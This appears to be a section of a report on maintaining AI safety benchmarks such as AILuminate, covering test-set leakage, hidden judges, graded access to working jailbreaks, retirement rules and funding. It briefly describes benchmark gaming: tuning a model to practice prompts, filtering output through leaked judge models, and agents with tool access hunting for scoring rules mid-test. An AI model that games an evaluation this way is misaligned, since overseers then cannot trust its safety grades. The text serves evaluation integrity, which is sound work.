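A model that does better on the practice set than on the official one has probably been tuned to the practice prompts. MLCommons' overview of AILuminate doesn't report this difference for any model. The difference is easy to confuse with the "resilience gap", which compares a model's ordinary safety score with its score under jailbreak attack. MLCommons found that all 39 models did worse under attack, but that result measures the effect of jailbreaks rather than leakage.

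AILuminate is large enough to detect even a small practice–official gap. For a model that breaks the rules on 2% of prompts, and treating the prompts as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.02\times0.98}{12{,}000}}\approx0.0018$$

or 0.18 percentage points. A gap of half a point would therefore be strong evidence of tuning.

The absence of a gap would be much less reassuring. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on half of a reasoning benchmark, its scores rose equally on both halves. The same suppliers wrote AILuminate's practice and official prompts, probably in a similar style, so training on the practice prompts could improve the official grade just as much. MLCommons can rotate reserve prompts into the official set to check for overfitting. This check would reveal more if the reserve prompts came from suppliers who wrote none of the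 practice set.

A model's AILuminate grade can also change even if the model stays the same. The top grade requires violations on fewer than 0.1% of prompts. The other grades depend on the ratio of a system's violation rate to that of a reference, which is the worse of the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good", and a ratio of 3 or more earns "Poor". A system with a violation rate of 1% would be "Good" if the reference's rate were 0.8%, but "Poor" if better small models lowered the reference's rate to 0.3%. Updating the reference keeps the standard current, and using a ratio cancels out some of the judge's errors. But comparing grades from different years requires knowing the reference's violation rate in each year.

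### The price of secrecy

Nobody outside the maintainers' team can check a hidden label. Engelen and colleagues could repair or relabel more than a fifth of CIC-IDS2017 only because its makers had released the raw packets. If the makers had published only scores, most of the errors would probably still be undiscovered. Outsiders also can't check the unshared custom data common in intrusion detection papers, and nobody knows how many faults they contain.

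MLCommons also keeps secret which models judge the answers in AILuminate. A developer who had these models could use them to filter a chatbot's output and get a perfect score without making the chatbot perfectly safe. This is a good reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders have to trust the maintainers on the part of the benchmark that most needs checking. The judge tends to label safe answers as unsafe, and Ghosh and colleagues consider its mistakes the largest source of error they have observed.

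Publishing a random sample is a partial remedy. If outsiders found 36 faulty prompts among 1,200 randomly chosen practice prompts, they could estimate that between about 2% and 4% of the official prompts are faulty, because both sets come from the same pool. The maintainers could also let independent auditors see the official prompts, the answers and the judge's verdicts under a confidentiality agreement.

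The maintainers could publish a content hash of the hidden set before testing begins, then release the prompts, answers and verdicts when they retire the set. Anyone could then recalculate the hash to confirm that these were the original prompts, and check the old grades for errors. These checks would come too late to protect the people who first relied on the grades, but the prospect of them gives maintainers a reason to be careful.

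Hidden prompts also become less secret with use. To test a hosted model, the maintainers have to send the prompts to its developer's servers, which Ghosh and colleagues list as a way a benchmark can fail. Contracts can forbid the developer from keeping or studying the prompts, but such contracts are hard to enforce. Agents with tool access might also search for the scoring rules during a test, so maintainers should keep both the rules and the prompts on systems the agents can't reach.

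### Graded access for hazardous items

Secrecy also keeps working attacks away from people who would use them. Since this risk varies greatly between items, a corpus could have four levels of access:

| Level | Contents | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Documentation, harmless prompts, plain requests about less severe harms | Anyone |
| Registered | The full practice set, jailbreaks that developers have had time to fix | Researchers who identify themselves and accept a licence |
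| Restricted | Jailbreaks that still work, answers that would help someone cause serious harm | Vetted researchers, working on the maintainers' systems |
| Hidden | Official test prompts, hidden anchors | Maintainers and auditors |

Items should move between access levels as their danger changes. For example, a jailbreak could move from restricted to registered access once the affected developers have fixed it, or after a set period if they don't respond. An answer with usable weapon instructions should stay restricted, because no model update makes the instructions harmless.

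Access rules can easily exclude the wrong people. IMPACT, a repository of more than 450 datasets, gives access only to researchers in the United States and a few other approved locations, according to Goldschmidt and Chudá. Location is easy to check but is a poor guide to whether an applicant is trustworthy. Restricting access this way also reduces the number of people who might find errors. Maintainers of a red-teaming corpus could instead publish their access criteria, set a deadline for answering applications, and report how many they reject.

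### When to retire a corpus

Maintainers should choose their retirement triggers before results arrive, so that nobody can keep a flattering test or drop an embarrassing one. These thresholds are suggestions:

| Trigger | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Fewer than half of the pairs of current models have separate 95% confidence intervals | Stop using the corpus to rank models |
| Proven leakage | Test items turn up in a model's training data | Remove those items from comparisons that include the model, and replace them in the next version |
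| Label error | An audit finds enough errors to change the order of the leading models | Correct the labels and recalculate the scores, or retire the corpus if that is impossible |
| Age | A yearly comparison with fresh prompts gives a clearly different ranking | Replace the corpus |

Zhang and colleagues' separability measure suits the saturation test, but its result depends on which models are compared. Including a few very unsafe models would make almost any corpus look useful. The result also depends on corpus size. A small corpus can fail just because its confidence intervals are wide, in which case adding prompts may be enough for it to pass. HarmBench, with a separability of 75.6%, was not yet saturated by this measure for their ten models.

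Age alone is a weak reason to retire a corpus that still ranks models much as fresh prompts do. But a corpus that hasn't been reviewed for more than a year should carry a warning, because its users can't know whether its rankings still roughly match those from fresh prompts.

AILuminate already has rules for deprecated versions. Anyone who publishes results from a deprecated version must state prominently that the results are obsolete and unsuitable for safety decisions. New results from an old version may appear only in internal work or in scientific publications that also report results from the newest version. Developers who break the benchmark's rules may lose access to its trademarks, and MLCommons may permanently ban their systems.

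MLCommons can enforce the retirement of its official prompts because it holds them and can stop testing on them. Intrusion detection researchers had no such power over KDD Cup 99. Creech and Hu subtitled a 2013 paper *Time to retire the KDD collection*, six years after Brugger's letter, but other researchers kept using the data. Nobody can recall the copies of AdvBench either, so its retirement would depend on reviewers and on warnings at the sites that host it.

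Maintainers also need a list of what can go wrong, so that they can decide when a corpus needs repair or retirement. Ghosh and colleagues list about 50 failure modes, from defining the task to long-term upkeep, and record which remedies AILuminate has adopted. To guard against leaks of the test set, for instance, MLCommons withholds the prompts and compares results on new and old ones, but it had not begun actively monitoring the internet for leaked copies. The list is a self-assessment, but it is useful partly because it records the remedies that MLCommons did not adopt.

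Goldschmidt and Chudá list eleven desirable properties for intrusion detection data, including complete labels, documentation, diversity and timeliness. Outsiders cannot check several of these without access to the data. Zhang and colleagues' criteria are easy to calculate from test results, but faulty labels can raise the scores. For example, if a harmless request is labelled "harmful" and the judge accepts that label, every model that answers it helpfully makes the benchmark look more effective. Maintainers should check the labels before calculating these scores.

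A retired corpus remains useful for reproducing old results, testing judges and teaching. Developers can also run it as a relapse test or train guardrail models on it. A low attack success rate on a retired corpus should not appear in a new model's safety claims, except as a relapse result.

### Who could pay for upkeep

Maintaining a corpus requires money long after the first paper is published. The AILuminate family has grown to 59,624 test prompts and 109 tested models, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. Volunteers led the eight groups that developed version 1.0, contractors handled most of the business and infrastructure decisions, and companies sponsored the work. Sponsors could choose to have their systems included in the first results. The balance of academia, small companies and large companies on MLCommons' board offers some protection,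 but people who run a benchmark still have a reason to avoid upsetting the companies they grade if they also depend on them.

Testing fees are a natural way to pay for new prompts, since developers benefit from a credible grade. The fee should be the same whatever the result, and paying it should give developers no say in choosing prompts or retirement thresholds. Governments and research foundations are better placed to fund label audits, because few developers would pay for an audit that might show their good grade was wrong. Universities and research institutes could host the error log, as Fraunhofer FKIE does for CoMIDDS.

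Funders of new corpora could also reserve part of each grant, perhaps a fifth, for corrections and replacement prompts, and release it in yearly instalments after the maintainers publish a review. If the maintainers stopped, the funder could offer the remaining money to another team, which would take over the public files, hidden prompts and stored answers.
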